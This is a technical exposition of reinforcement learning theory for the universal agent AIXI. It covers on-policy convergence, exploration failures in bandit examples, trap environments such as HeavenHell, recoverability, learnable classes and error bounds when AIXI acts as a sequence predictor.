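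Blackwell and Dubins's theorem sets no time limit, but for geometric discounting the entropy bound gives a rough one. A discount factor of 0.99, for example, has an effective horizon of 459 steps. The relative entropy between $\mu$'s and $\xi$'s forecasts for a block of 459 steps is the expected sum of the one-step terms. Each one-step term belongs to at most 459 such blocks, so the block entropies add up to at most $459\,K(\mu)\ln2$. Half of this bounds the sum of the squared distances between the block forecasts, by the same inequality that turned entropy into squared error in the proof for prediction. With $K(\mu)=100$ bits, AIXI's estimate of its own value is off by more than 0.11 on at most about 1.6 million steps in expectation. If the discount function's effective horizon keeps growing, this calculation gives no finite limit, although convergence still holds.

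On-policy convergence also holds for predictors other than AIXI's mixture. Leike proves it for an agent that relies, at each step, on the single hypothesis that minimises the sum of its complexity and the code length of the percepts under it. He also proves a result for the speed prior, a mixture that gives less weight to slow programs. This result requires that the effective horizon is bounded and that the environment's probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, and the error vanishes only when averaged over time.

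The convergence result also holds for bad policies. An agent that took the worst available action at every step would learn the value of doing so just as reliably. Convergence of $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ to $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ means that the agent eventually gets about as much reward as it expects, which may be very little.

### Where the argument stops

Let $\pi^{\mu}$ be a policy that is optimal in the true environment, and $\pi^{\xi}$ AIXI's policy. Adding and subtracting the mixture's estimates for both policies splits the gap between the optimal value and AIXI's value. All values below are conditional on the history that AIXI has produced:

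$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}=\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^{\mu}}_{\mu}-V^{\pi^{\mu}}_{\xi}\big)}_{\text{error about the best policy}}+\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^{\mu}}_{\xi}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\xi}\big)}_{\text{AIXI's preference}}+\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\xi}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}\big)}_{\text{error about AIXI's policy}}$$

The error about AIXI's policy tends to zero by on-policy convergence. AIXI's preference is never positive, because no policy has a higher value in $\xi$ than $\pi^{\xi}$. Any lasting gap must therefore come from the error about the best policy. The proof does not show that this error vanishes, because $\pi^{\mu}$ may take actions that AIXI never takes, and the average in the entropy bound does not include the histories that would follow them.

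The proof of the predictor's loss bound uses the same split for a single step. Both errors in that proof concern the probabilities of the same next symbol, so a predictor that is accurate about one action is accurate about all of them. For an agent, the two errors can concern different percepts, and the agent observes only one of them.

In a variant of the entropy bound, the limit on prediction errors for an action depends on how likely the policy is to take it. If a policy gives an action $a$ a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, the expected errors $d_k(a)$ add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln2/\varepsilon$. With $K(\mu)=100$ bits and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 6,900. The limit grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and there is no limit for an action that the policy never takes. AIXI always takes an action with the highest value in $\xi$, so unless several actions tie, all others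 have probability zero.

The decomposition also shows which errors in the mixture's value estimates can last. If the mixture overestimates a policy's value enough to make that policy look best, AIXI follows it, and on-policy convergence corrects the estimate for as long as AIXI keeps following it. But AIXI may never follow a policy whose value the mixture underestimates, so it may never receive the percepts that would correct the estimate. Whenever AIXI's value stays below the optimal value, the mixture must be underestimating the best policy's value by at least the size of the gap, apart from an error that tends to zero.

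Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take. Their proofs use a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the mixture while the agent follows a given policy, and different predictions only after the agent deviates. The hypothesis's weight relative to the mixture stays constant for as long as the agent follows that policy, because Bayesian updating multiplies the weights of two hypotheses by the same factor whenever they assign the same probability to the percept the agent receives. If they agree on every percept received, the ratio between their weights always remains the one set by the prior.

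In *AIXIJS*, a thesis on a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, Aslanides (2016) contrasts AIXI with passive Bayesian learners, which can overcome any bias in a universal prior if they see enough data. He attributes the persistence of false hypotheses to environments that the agent cannot tell apart while following its policy, and gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The example fits the contrast badly, because anyone can refute that hypothesis by waiting until Wednesday and looking at an emerald. Versions with later dates always remain, but their combined weight shrinks towards zero as the dates pass, whereas a hypothesis about an untried action keeps its weight however long the agent waits.

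### A safe arm and an unknown one

Suppose an agent can pull one of two arms at each step. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The other arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0. The agent's mixture contains only these two hypotheses, and it assigns probability $p$ to the one where the reward is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the current step carries a tenth of the remaining weight and the future carries nine tenths.

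If the agent never touches the unknown arm, its value is 0.6. If it tries the arm once, it learns everything. In the good case it stays with the arm and has a value of 1. In the bad case it receives nothing for one step and returns to the safe arm, for a value of $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. Trying the arm is worthwhile if

$$p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot0.54>0.6,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{0.06}{0.46}\approx0.13$$

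Suppose $p$ is 0.10. Trying the uncertain arm then has a value of 0.586, so the agent prefers the safe arm's 0.6. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 in both cases, so that reward leaves $p$ at 0.10, and the agent faces the same decision at the next step. Postponing the trial only postpones the same expected loss, so the agent never tries the uncertain arm.

If the good case is true, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever, so after 1,000 steps it has collected 600 instead of 1,000. Its predictions are still perfect from the start, because both hypotheses give the payment of 0.6 probability 1, so every $d_k(a_k)$ is zero. The entropy bound allows a total error of up to $\ln10\approx2.3$.

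The split of the gap depends slightly on which optimal policy is compared with AIXI. In the good case, always pulling the unknown arm is optimal. A policy that would stop pulling it after a payment of 0 is also optimal, because that payment never comes.

| | Always the unknown arm | Unknown arm until it pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the mixture | 0.100 | 0.586 |
| Error about the best policy | 0.900 | 0.414 |
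| AIXI's preference | −0.500 | −0.014 |
| Error about AIXI's policy | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Not trying the arm is the correct choice by the agent's own probabilities. Trying it has an expected loss of 0.054, because it lowers the value by 0.06 in the bad case, which has probability 0.9. Not trying it has an expected loss of 0.040, because it lowers the value by 0.4 in the good case, which has probability 0.1. The policy does best on average over the two cases but fails badly in the good one, and a guarantee such as Solomonoff's has to hold in each case separately.

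Complexity weights easily produce probabilities near 0.10. If the program for the good case is three bits longer than the one for the bad case, its weight is an eighth of the other's, and $p$ is 1/9, or about 0.11. Three extra bits raise a predictor's upper bound on total squared error by about 1, but they determine whether this agent tries the action once or takes a loss at every later step.

A more patient agent explores at lower probabilities. With discount factor $\gamma$, the threshold is $0.6(1-\gamma)/(1-0.6\gamma)$, which is about 0.015 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.0015 for $\gamma=0.999$. The threshold is above zero for every $\gamma$ below 1, so some prior probabilities are always too small to make the trial worthwhile. A good case whose program is only ten bits longer than the bad case's has $p\approx0.001$, which is below both of these thresholds.

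Bad luck can have the same effect as a pessimistic prior. In a modified example, the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 in the good case and 0.2 in the bad case, and pays 0 otherwise. The two cases are equally probable. The agent now tries the arm, because pulling it once and continuing only if it pays has a value of 0.626. If the first pull pays nothing, the probability of the good case falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even if two further pulls were enough to reveal which case holds, another pull would then be worth at most about 0.595, so the agent goes back to the safe arm and stays there.

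The agent stops pulling the arm as soon as the failures outnumber the successes. If the arm is good, this eventually happens with probability $0.2/0.8$, or one in four. In those runs, the agent then loses an expected 0.2 per step forever, even though its prior was even and it updated correctly on everything it saw.

The thresholds above do not transfer to AIXI, because its mixture contains far more than two hypotheses. In some of them, the unknown arm starts to give reward only after a thousand pulls, or pulling it changes the safe arm's reward. But the underlying problem does not depend on the number of hypotheses, because a low estimate of an arm's value keeps AIXI from pulling the arm and getting the evidence that would correct the estimate.

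### Two obstacles to convergence of behaviour

Hutter identified two reasons why AIXI's actions need not converge to those of an agent that knows $\mu$, even though the mixture's predictions converge.

One obstacle is that choosing a maximum is a discontinuous operation. If two actions have true values of 0.601 and 0.600, an error of 0.002 in one estimate can reverse their order. AIXI could therefore keep choosing differently from the informed agent indefinitely, however accurate its estimates became. Hutter weights each deviating choice by the value it loses, so a mistake between nearly equal actions gets almost no weight. The decomposition confirms that this obstacle is minor. If the mixture's estimates for the best policy and for AIXI's policy are both within $\delta$ of the truth, AIXI's value is within $2\delta$ of the optimal value, whichever action it picks.

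The more serious obstacle is the one in the two-arm example: convergence for the action taken does not imply convergence for the alternatives. Hutter states a condition under which it would. He calls an environment uniform if some constant $c$ exists such that, for every alternative action $a'$ and percept $e'$,

$$\big|\mu(e'\mid h_{<t}a')-\xi(e'\mid h_{<t}a')\big|\le c\,\big|\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big|$$

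at least on average over the percepts that $\mu$ generates. The left side is the mixture's error about something that did not happen, and the right side is a multiple of its error about what did. Because the error on the right tends to zero, all errors on the left must do so too. For uniform environments and a bounded horizon, Hutter says one can show that AIXI's wrong choices, weighted by their cost, become a vanishing fraction of all its choices.

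The condition holds when every action reveals as much as every other. Suppose the agent knows that one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but not which is which. After pulling either arm once, the agent knows the rewards of both, so the two errors vanish together.

Hutter adds, without giving an example, that some relevant environments are not uniform. The safe-arm problem is one of them. After every pull of the safe arm, the error on the right-hand side is zero, while the error about a payment of 1 from the good but untried arm is $1-0.10=0.90$. Multiplying zero by a constant cannot make it as large as 0.90. The same problem arises wherever taking the usual action gives no information about the alternative, such as when someone eats every day at the same restaurant and never tries the one next door.

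With a universal mixture, uniformity can fail even when the actions are closely linked, because the condition depends on $\xi$ as well as on $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is deterministic and AIXI settles on one action from some step onwards. Some program $\nu$ then agrees with $\mu$ on everything AIXI sees, but produces a different percept if AIXI takes any other action after that step. This program needs only a few more instructions than $\mu$, to specify the step, the action and the change. It never makes a wrong prediction on AIXI's history, so its weight never falls below its starting value of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The mixture's error about the other actions therefore also stays at or above $2^{-K(\nu)}$, while its error about the chosen action tends to zero. Uniformity fails even if all the actions follow one simple rule under $\mu$, because the mixture always gives some weight to a program that breaks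 the rule.

Such an error need not reduce the agent's reward. If the unknown arm in the example never gives a reward, the agent will forever estimate its chance of reward at 0.10 instead of 0, but it will still make the right choice at every step. Failure of uniformity therefore rules out one way of proving a guarantee, but it does not show that AIXI behaves badly in a given environment. The persistent errors affect AIXI's choices only if they change the order in which the mixture ranks the policies. Laurent Orseau has proved that they do so permanently in some computable environments.

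## Choices that cannot be undone

The agent that never tried the unknown arm had a better option, which was to pull it once. It would have lost at most 0.6 in reward and done well in both cases. In other environments every agent risks a permanent loss, because a single action, which it must take before it has learned anything, determines all later rewards.

Hutter's example of this goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper of 2000 that introduced AIXI, and he later named it HeavenHell. There are two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_i$ the reward at every step $t$, including the first, is

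$$r_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a_1=i\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In $\mu_1$, an agent whose first action is 1 goes to heaven and receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does afterwards. If its first action is 0, it goes to hell and receives 0 at every step. In $\mu_0$, the two actions are swapped.

An agent that knows the environment collects $m$ over $m$ steps. An agent that doesn't know it has an empty history at the first step, so its policy must begin in the same way in both environments. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy begins with action 1. Its expected total reward is $qm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-q)m$ in $\mu_0$, so its regret is

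$$(1-q)\,m\ \text{ in }\mu_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad q\,m\ \text{ in }\mu_0$$

These two numbers add up to $m$, so the larger is at least $m/2$. Later actions don't change this because they affect no reward. Hutter and Leike consider deterministic policies, for which $q$ is 0 or 1 and the regret in one environment is $m$. Tossing a fair coin for the first action lowers the worst-case regret to $m/2$, the minimum for any policy.

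A policy's $q$ does not depend on $m$, so in one of the two environments its expected average reward stays at least 1/2 below the best possible average for every $m$. Both environments are computable, so no policy is self-optimising over the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter point out that Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies therefore does not apply to that class.

Both environments also have very short programs, so their complexity $K(\mu)$ is a small constant, while the regret grows with $m$. Therefore no function of $K(\mu)$ can bound the regret of any agent in all computable environments.

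The agent fails here even though its beliefs are reasonable. If its mixture contains only these two environments, with equal weights, the first reward reveals which one is true. The total relative entropy is $\ln2\approx0.69$, all of it from the first step. After that, the agent correctly predicts what would follow every action, including those it doesn't take. Unlike the agent in the untried-arm example, which never got the evidence it needed, this agent gets complete evidence just after making a choice it cannot undo.

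### A wrong prediction costs one step

Suppose a predictor guesses wrongly for $k$ steps and then learns the source. From step $k+1$ it makes the same guesses as the informed predictor, about the same sequence, and earns the same rewards, so its regret never exceeds $k$. A wrong guess could lead to hell only if later symbols or rewards depended on it, and then the problem would no longer be prediction.

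Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, define a property that captures this difference. They compare an agent that has taken $k-1$ arbitrary actions and only then learns the true environment with an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning. Let $r^*_i$ be the rewards of the agent that was always optimal and $r_i$ those of the latecomer. An environment is value-stable if, after every history, the latecomer has a policy for which

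$$\mathbb P\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n}(r^*_i-r_i)>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\;\Big|\;h_{<k}\Big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$$

Here $d(k,\varepsilon)$ must grow more slowly than $k$, and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ must be finite. In other words, the reward the latecomer loses while catching up must be small compared with the time it has wasted. Prediction problems meet the condition with $d=1$ and $\varphi=0$, however many mistakes came before. In hell the shortfall grows by 1 at every step, so no such $d$ exists.

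A class of prediction problems can still be too large to learn. Ryabko and Hutter consider the class of all binary sequences, computable or not. For every deterministic predictor, this class contains a sequence that differs from the predictor's guess at every step. The class is uncountable, while the set of computable sequences is countable. The sequence that always contradicts Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so computable sequences do not pose this problem for it.

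### A limit on every agent

An agent that gives $\mu_1$ weight 0.7 and $\mu_0$ weight 0.3 should begin with action 1. Its weighted average regret is then $0.3m$, the lowest of any policy. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI makes this choice, so HeavenHell gives no reason to prefer another agent. The same is true of larger classes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) states that no agent can guarantee bounded regret when there are many environments with many different traps.

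But some losses are avoidable, like the one in the two-arm example, which a single trial would have prevented. Regret that grows in proportion to time can therefore come from traps, which no agent can be sure of avoiding, or from too little exploration, which a different agent could correct.

Hutter considered regret too harsh a standard for cases like HeavenHell. He suggested counting the wrong first action as one wrong decision instead of $m$ lost rewards, since a single mistake made with too little information deserves little blame. This leads to asymptotic optimality, which measures the agent's performance from its current history. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), asymptotic optimality is much weaker than sublinear regret, which means regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

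Some policies are better than others even in environments with traps. Ryabko and Hutter define the worst-case optimal value of an environment as the long-run average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible beginning. They prove that for any countable class of environments in which an agent can always return to this level quickly, a single policy attains at least this average in every environment in the class. In HeavenHell the level is 0, so the guarantee is trivial. If hell had two levers, one of which gave a reward of 0.3 per step and the other nothing, the policy would have to find the better lever.

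### Recoverable environments

A theorem that guarantees small regret must assume that the environment has no traps. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after every possible history, some policy can still reach the same long-run average reward (more precisely, the same upper limit of the average) as the best policy from the start. This condition rules out traps, but it doesn't guarantee that a self-optimising policy exists, because recovery may take too long.

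Their counterexample, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, has two actions. Action $a$ always gives reward 1/2. In environment $\nu_0$, action $b$ always gives reward 0. In environment $\nu_s$, for $s=1,2,3,\ldots$, action $b$ gives reward 0 until the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and has completed a run of $b$'s longer than the total number of $a$'s so far, and it gives reward 1 after that. Every mistake can be undone, since an agent that has taken $a$ a thousand times can still get the higher reward after about a thousand $b$'s in a row.

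To succeed in every $\nu_s$, an agent must keep making such runs for as long as $b$ gives no reward. If the true environment is $\nu_0$, the agent's average reward is below 1/4 at the end of each run, although 1/2 was available. No policy is therefore self-optimising over this class. Ryabko and Hutter prove, however, that a self-optimising policy exists for every countable class of value-stable environments, which must allow fast recovery. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Such a process is value-stable if it has finitely many states and some policy can visit every state again and again, so the result covers any countable class of processes that meet these conditions.

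Leike uses the word "recoverable" for a different condition, which involves discounting. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable in his sense if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb E^{\pi^{\mu}}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

The first term is the value still attainable at step $t$ if the agent has followed the optimal policy $\pi^{\mu}$. The second is the value still attainable if it has followed some other policy $\pi$, possibly the worst one, and switches to optimal behaviour at step $t$. The difference must go to zero as $t$ grows. In HeavenHell it is always 1, for every discount function.

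Whether an agent can recover from a milder mistake depends on the discounting. Suppose the agent can always get back to a reward of 1 per step, but only after ten steps without reward. The table gives the effective horizon and the value the agent loses through those ten steps.

| Discount function | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Loss at step 10,000 | Loss at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^k$ | 459 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
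| $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$ | about 9,200 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| $1/k^2$ | about 99 million | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

With geometric discounting, the detour reduces the agent's value by the same amount at every step, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike calls recoverability a very strong assumption in that case, because the environment itself would have to allow ever faster recovery. With a growing horizon, an environment is recoverable if it has finitely many hidden states and the agent can always get from any lasting state to any other.

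### From eventual optimality to small regret

Leike's theorem concerns a policy $\pi$ that is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap $\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mu}[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})]$ tends to zero. The regret of $\pi$ grows more slowly than $m$ if $\mu$ is recoverable, the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

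The proof compares $\pi$ with the policy that collects the most reward in $m$ steps. By recoverability, the value still attainable after a long time is nearly the same in expectation for both. Asymptotic optimality ensures that $\pi$ gets nearly all of this value, and the other policy can get at most all of it. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $t_0$, independent of $m$, such that from step $t_0$ on, the other policy's expected discounted reward exceeds that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon$.

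Regret is an undiscounted sum, so a further step is necessary. Leike writes the undiscounted sum as a weighted combination of discounted sums that begin at $t_0$, $t_0+1$ and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first has weight 100 and every other has weight 1. The result is

$$R_m\;\le\;H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\,t_0+\varepsilon\,(m+1)$$

where $R_m$ is the regret over $m$ steps and $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight at step $m$ remains. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $t_0=10{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000{,}000$, the limit is about 20,400, or 2 per cent of $m$. Since $t_0$ can be arbitrarily late, the theorem gives no rate comparable to Solomonoff's bound.

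The conditions on discounting prevent two problems. If some steps have no weight, or much less weight than their neighbours, a policy can waste reward at those steps without noticeably lowering its value. If the horizon grows in proportion to time, as it does with $1/k^2$, the policy may repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its current horizon on exploration and so lose a fixed fraction of all reward to date. The function $e^{-\sqrt k}/\sqrt k$ avoids both problems. Its horizon grows, so recovery takes up a smaller fraction of it, but slowly enough for the theorem to apply.

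Recoverability alone does not help a Bayesian agent that explores too little. The environment with the good unknown arm is recoverable, since the agent can start pulling that arm at any time and receive a reward of 1 from then on. The cautious agent still has regret of $0.4m$, because it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike's example has one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. A policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses a total reward of 20 in a million steps. But at each of those steps its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the gap does not converge to zero.

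*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) applies the theorem to the policy that is optimal for the true environment under discounting. In a recoverable environment, this policy has sublinear regret. In other environments its regret can be linear, even though it is computed from the true environment, because discounting gives little weight to distant rewards. Suppose an agent must choose once between a reward of 0.6 at every step and a reward of 0 for 20 steps followed by 1 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the delayed option has a value of only $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, so the policy takes the 0.6. Over $m$ steps its regret is $0.4m-20$.

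### Learnable classes

Learning theory starts from the class of environments and asks whether any agent could do well in all of them. A common definition uses geometric discounting and lets the discount factor approach 1, so that the agent has more and more time in which early losses can become negligible. A class is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, which may depend on $\gamma$ but not on the true environment, such that for every $\mu$ in the class

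$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi_\gamma}_{\mu}\to0\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1$$

with both values taken at the start. This difference is the regret, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The two-arm class is learnable because a policy that tries the unknown arm once loses nothing in the good case and $0.6(1-\gamma)$ in the bad one, which is 0.006 for $\gamma=0.99$. HeavenHell is not learnable, because for every $\gamma$ a policy's losses in the two environments add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

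Ryabko and Hutter's class with slow recovery is learnable under this definition, although no single policy is self-optimising over it. The agent can take $a$ about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ times, then take $b$ one more time than that, and keep whichever action gives more reward. For $\gamma=0.9999$, the trial lasts 201 steps and lowers value by at most about 0.02. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this loss vanishes and the trial becomes long enough to detect any given $\nu_s$. An agent that knows its discount factor can make one long trial at the start, whereas a self-optimising policy has to repeat the trial for ever.

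*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it. A trap makes a class of environments unlearnable only if the agent can't safely find out where it is. A policy could avoid hell if action 0 led there in every environment of the class, or if a sign named the right action before the first choice. In HeavenHell, the action that is safe in one environment leads to hell in the other, and nothing distinguishes the two environments before the agent chooses.

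According to Kosoy, most known regret bounds either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes. In the episodic approach, either the environment returns to its initial state after each episode, or the definition of regret takes the consequences of earlier episodes as given. Under that definition, an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret.

Kosoy's own approach keeps the traps and adds an advisor, to whom the agent can delegate an action. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability. In HeavenHell, delegating the first action would be enough. For a finite number of Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, Kosoy proves that the scaled regret is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Reducing $1-\gamma$ by a factor of 10,000 therefore cuts this bound to a tenth, while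 the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

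## Finding a good action by trial

Ruling out traps does not restore a useful bound in terms of complexity. Hutter shows this with an example he calls OnlyOne, in which a mistake wastes one step and has no later consequences. The agent can choose from many actions. One of them, $a^*$, always gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. The agent observes only its reward.

An agent that knows $a^*$ makes no errors, but one that doesn't can only try one action after another. If there are $N$ candidates, a deterministic policy tries at most $N-1$ of them in the first $N-1$ steps, so it makes $N-1$ errors in those steps if $a^*$ is an action it left out. Trying the actions in random order lowers the expected number of errors to $(N-1)/2$, and no policy has a lower expected number in the worst case.

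A program for the environment must contain a specification of $a^*$ and a short rule that is the same for every $a^*$. If there are $2^{20}$ actions, specifying one takes about 20 bits for most of them, so $K(\mu)$ is about 20 plus a constant. In the worst case, the agent then makes 1,048,575 errors, while Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 20 on a deterministic sequence with a complexity of 20 bits. If specifying an action takes 1,000 bits, the agent's worst case is about $10^{301}$ errors.

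An agent can achieve an error bound of order $2^{K(\mu)}$ in OnlyOne by trying the actions in order of complexity, because there are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits. But Hutter considers such a bound vacuous, since the lifetimes of interest are far shorter than $2^{K(\mu)}$ steps. Hutter proves in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that a predictor's errors stay close to the informed predictor's. In OnlyOne, however, the informed agent makes no errors, and we can infer almost nothing from that about how long an uninformed agent will need.

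### What a failed trial reveals

Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with equal weights on all $2^{20}$ candidates for $a^*$. A failed trial eliminates one candidate and raises the weights of the others very slightly. The table shows how many bits the agent has gained about $a^*$, that is, how many times the number of remaining candidates has halved.

| Failed trials | Candidates left | Bits gained |
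|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 0.0000014 |
| 524,288 | 524,288 | 1 |
| 1,032,192 | 16,384 | 6 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 20 |

The agent predicts its failures accurately, giving failure a probability of more than 0.999999 before the first trial. The negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the rewards it received sum to exactly $\ln 2^{20}\approx13.9$, whether it finds $a^*$ on the first trial or the last. The entropy bound therefore holds throughout the search, and it allows a million errors because a correctly predicted failure adds almost nothing to the sum.

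A predictor that guesses the likelier symbol cannot fail so uninformatively, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

Two locks, each with 20 two-way switches, illustrate the difference. The first signals after each switch whether the setting is right, so an agent can open it with at most 20 errors. The second opens only when all 20 switches are right and gives no other signal, so opening it can take $2^{20}$ attempts. Both locks have a complexity of about 20 bits, but the agent learns much less from an error on the second.

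The problem doesn't require a large set of actions either. With the second lock, the agent sets one switch per step and has only two actions to choose from, but an attempt now takes 20 steps, and the search can last about 21 million steps. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds a related difficulty for agents that plan with a learned predictor. Its bounds depend on coverage, which measures roughly how well the data represent the histories a plan may lead to, and in one of its examples the coverage term grows exponentially with the horizon. Its planning theorems also compare the agent with the best Bayesian policy rather than with a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment.

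A discounting agent may never start the search. With $\gamma=0.99$ and equal weights on the $N=2^{20}$ actions, the value of searching is about $1/\big(N(1-\gamma)\big)\approx0.000095$. If another action always gave a reward of 0.0001, the agent would take it forever.

Hutter also considers a more general search problem, in which the agent proposes arguments for an unknown function and tries to keep the sum of the function's values small. OnlyOne is the case where the function is 0 at $a^*$ and 1 elsewhere. He reports a proof that, if the set of arguments is finite and the agent's lifetime is long enough, an agent whose mixture contains only such functions tries every argument. At the time, there was no rigorous result on how good its guesses were.

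### AIXI as a sequence predictor

OnlyOne is hard for every agent, so it can't be used to tell whether AIXI makes more errors than necessary. A better test is sequence prediction, where Solomonoff's predictor is known to make few errors. AIXI's action $a_t$ is now its guess at the bit $z_t$ of a binary sequence, and as before, the reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. AIXI needs no other observation, because it can work out the bit from its guess and the reward.

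If the agent knows $\mu$, the task reduces exactly to prediction. The agent guesses the more probable bit at every step, whatever its horizon, and its undiscounted value over $m$ steps is $m$ minus its expected number of errors.

The reduction fails when $\xi$ replaces $\mu$. In a true prediction task, guessing 0 is right exactly when guessing 1 would be wrong, so their success probabilities add up to 1. AIXI's mixture also contains programs that break this symmetry. In some, every guess earns a reward, in others none does, and in others only a guess of 0 is ever rewarded. The mixture might give a guess of 0 a success probability of 0.02 and a guess of 1 a success probability of 0.01. AIXI then guesses 0, and if that is wrong, only 2 per cent of the mixture's weight is eliminated.

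Hutter attributes the difficulty to AIXI's mixture assigning probabilities to percepts but not to actions. Solomonoff's mixture already has the symmetry because it assigns probabilities to the bits themselves.

Hutter does prove a bound for deterministic sequences if AIXI looks only one step ahead and so always chooses the guess with the highest immediate probability of reward. (With longer horizons, some universal machines make AIXI go on guessing badly.) Let $K(z)$ be the complexity of the whole sequence, and let $Q_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives to the first $t$ rewards, given AIXI's guesses:

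$$Q_t=\xi(r_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

One program in the mixture contains the sequence and compares every guess with it. The program's length is $K(z)+c$ for some constant $c$, so its weight is $\alpha=2^{-K(z)-c}$. The mixture therefore gives the correct rewards a probability of at least $\alpha$ for any series of guesses.

Now suppose AIXI guesses wrongly at step $t$ and receives a reward of 0. The two possible rewards share at most the probability $Q_{t-1}$, so

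$$Q_t\le Q_{t-1}-\xi(r_{<t}1\mid a_{<t}a_t)$$

AIXI chose $a_t$ because no other guess had a higher probability of reward. In particular, the correct guess $z_t$ did not, and its probability was at least $\alpha$:

$$\xi(r_{<t}1\mid a_{<t}a_t)\ge\xi(r_{<t}1\mid a_{<t}z_t)\ge\alpha$$

Each error thus lowers $Q_t$ by at least $\alpha$. Since $Q_t$ starts at no more than 1, never rises and can't become negative, AIXI makes at most $1/\alpha=2^{K(z)+c}$ errors.

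The proof for Solomonoff's predictor allows at most $K$ errors, because each error halves the corresponding quantity. In the proof for AIXI, each error only subtracts a fixed amount, so the proof allows up to $2^{K+c}$ errors. If $K$ is 20 bits and we ignore $c$, the limits are 20 errors for Solomonoff's predictor and about a million for AIXI.

Hutter suspects that AIXI does better than the proof shows. He has "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a bound proportional to $K(z)$ exists. One reason is that the two rules look alike, since each picks the symbol with the highest probability under $\xi$. The other is that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more than about $K(z)$ errors.

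The similarity of the rules is weak evidence, because the same rule can fail badly with a different mixture. Suppose the true sequence is all ones and has weight $\alpha=2^{-20}$. The remaining weight is divided among nearly a million alternatives $\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots$, each slightly heavier than $\alpha$. In $\nu_t$, the only reward is for guessing 0 at step $t$. At step 1, only $\nu_1$ rewards a guess of 0 and only the true sequence rewards a guess of 1. Since $\nu_1$ is heavier, the agent guesses 0 and is wrong. This eliminates $\nu_1$, but $\nu_2$ leads to the same error at step 2, and the agent makes nearly a million errors before it first guesses 1.

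The mixture in this example isn't universal. In a universal mixture, the sequence of ones has a short program and a large weight, and for each rival there is another program of nearly the same length that rewards the opposite guess. Still, the example shows that a bound based only on the true sequence's weight can't be much better than $1/\alpha$, so a proof of Hutter's conjecture would have to use some further property of the universal mixture.

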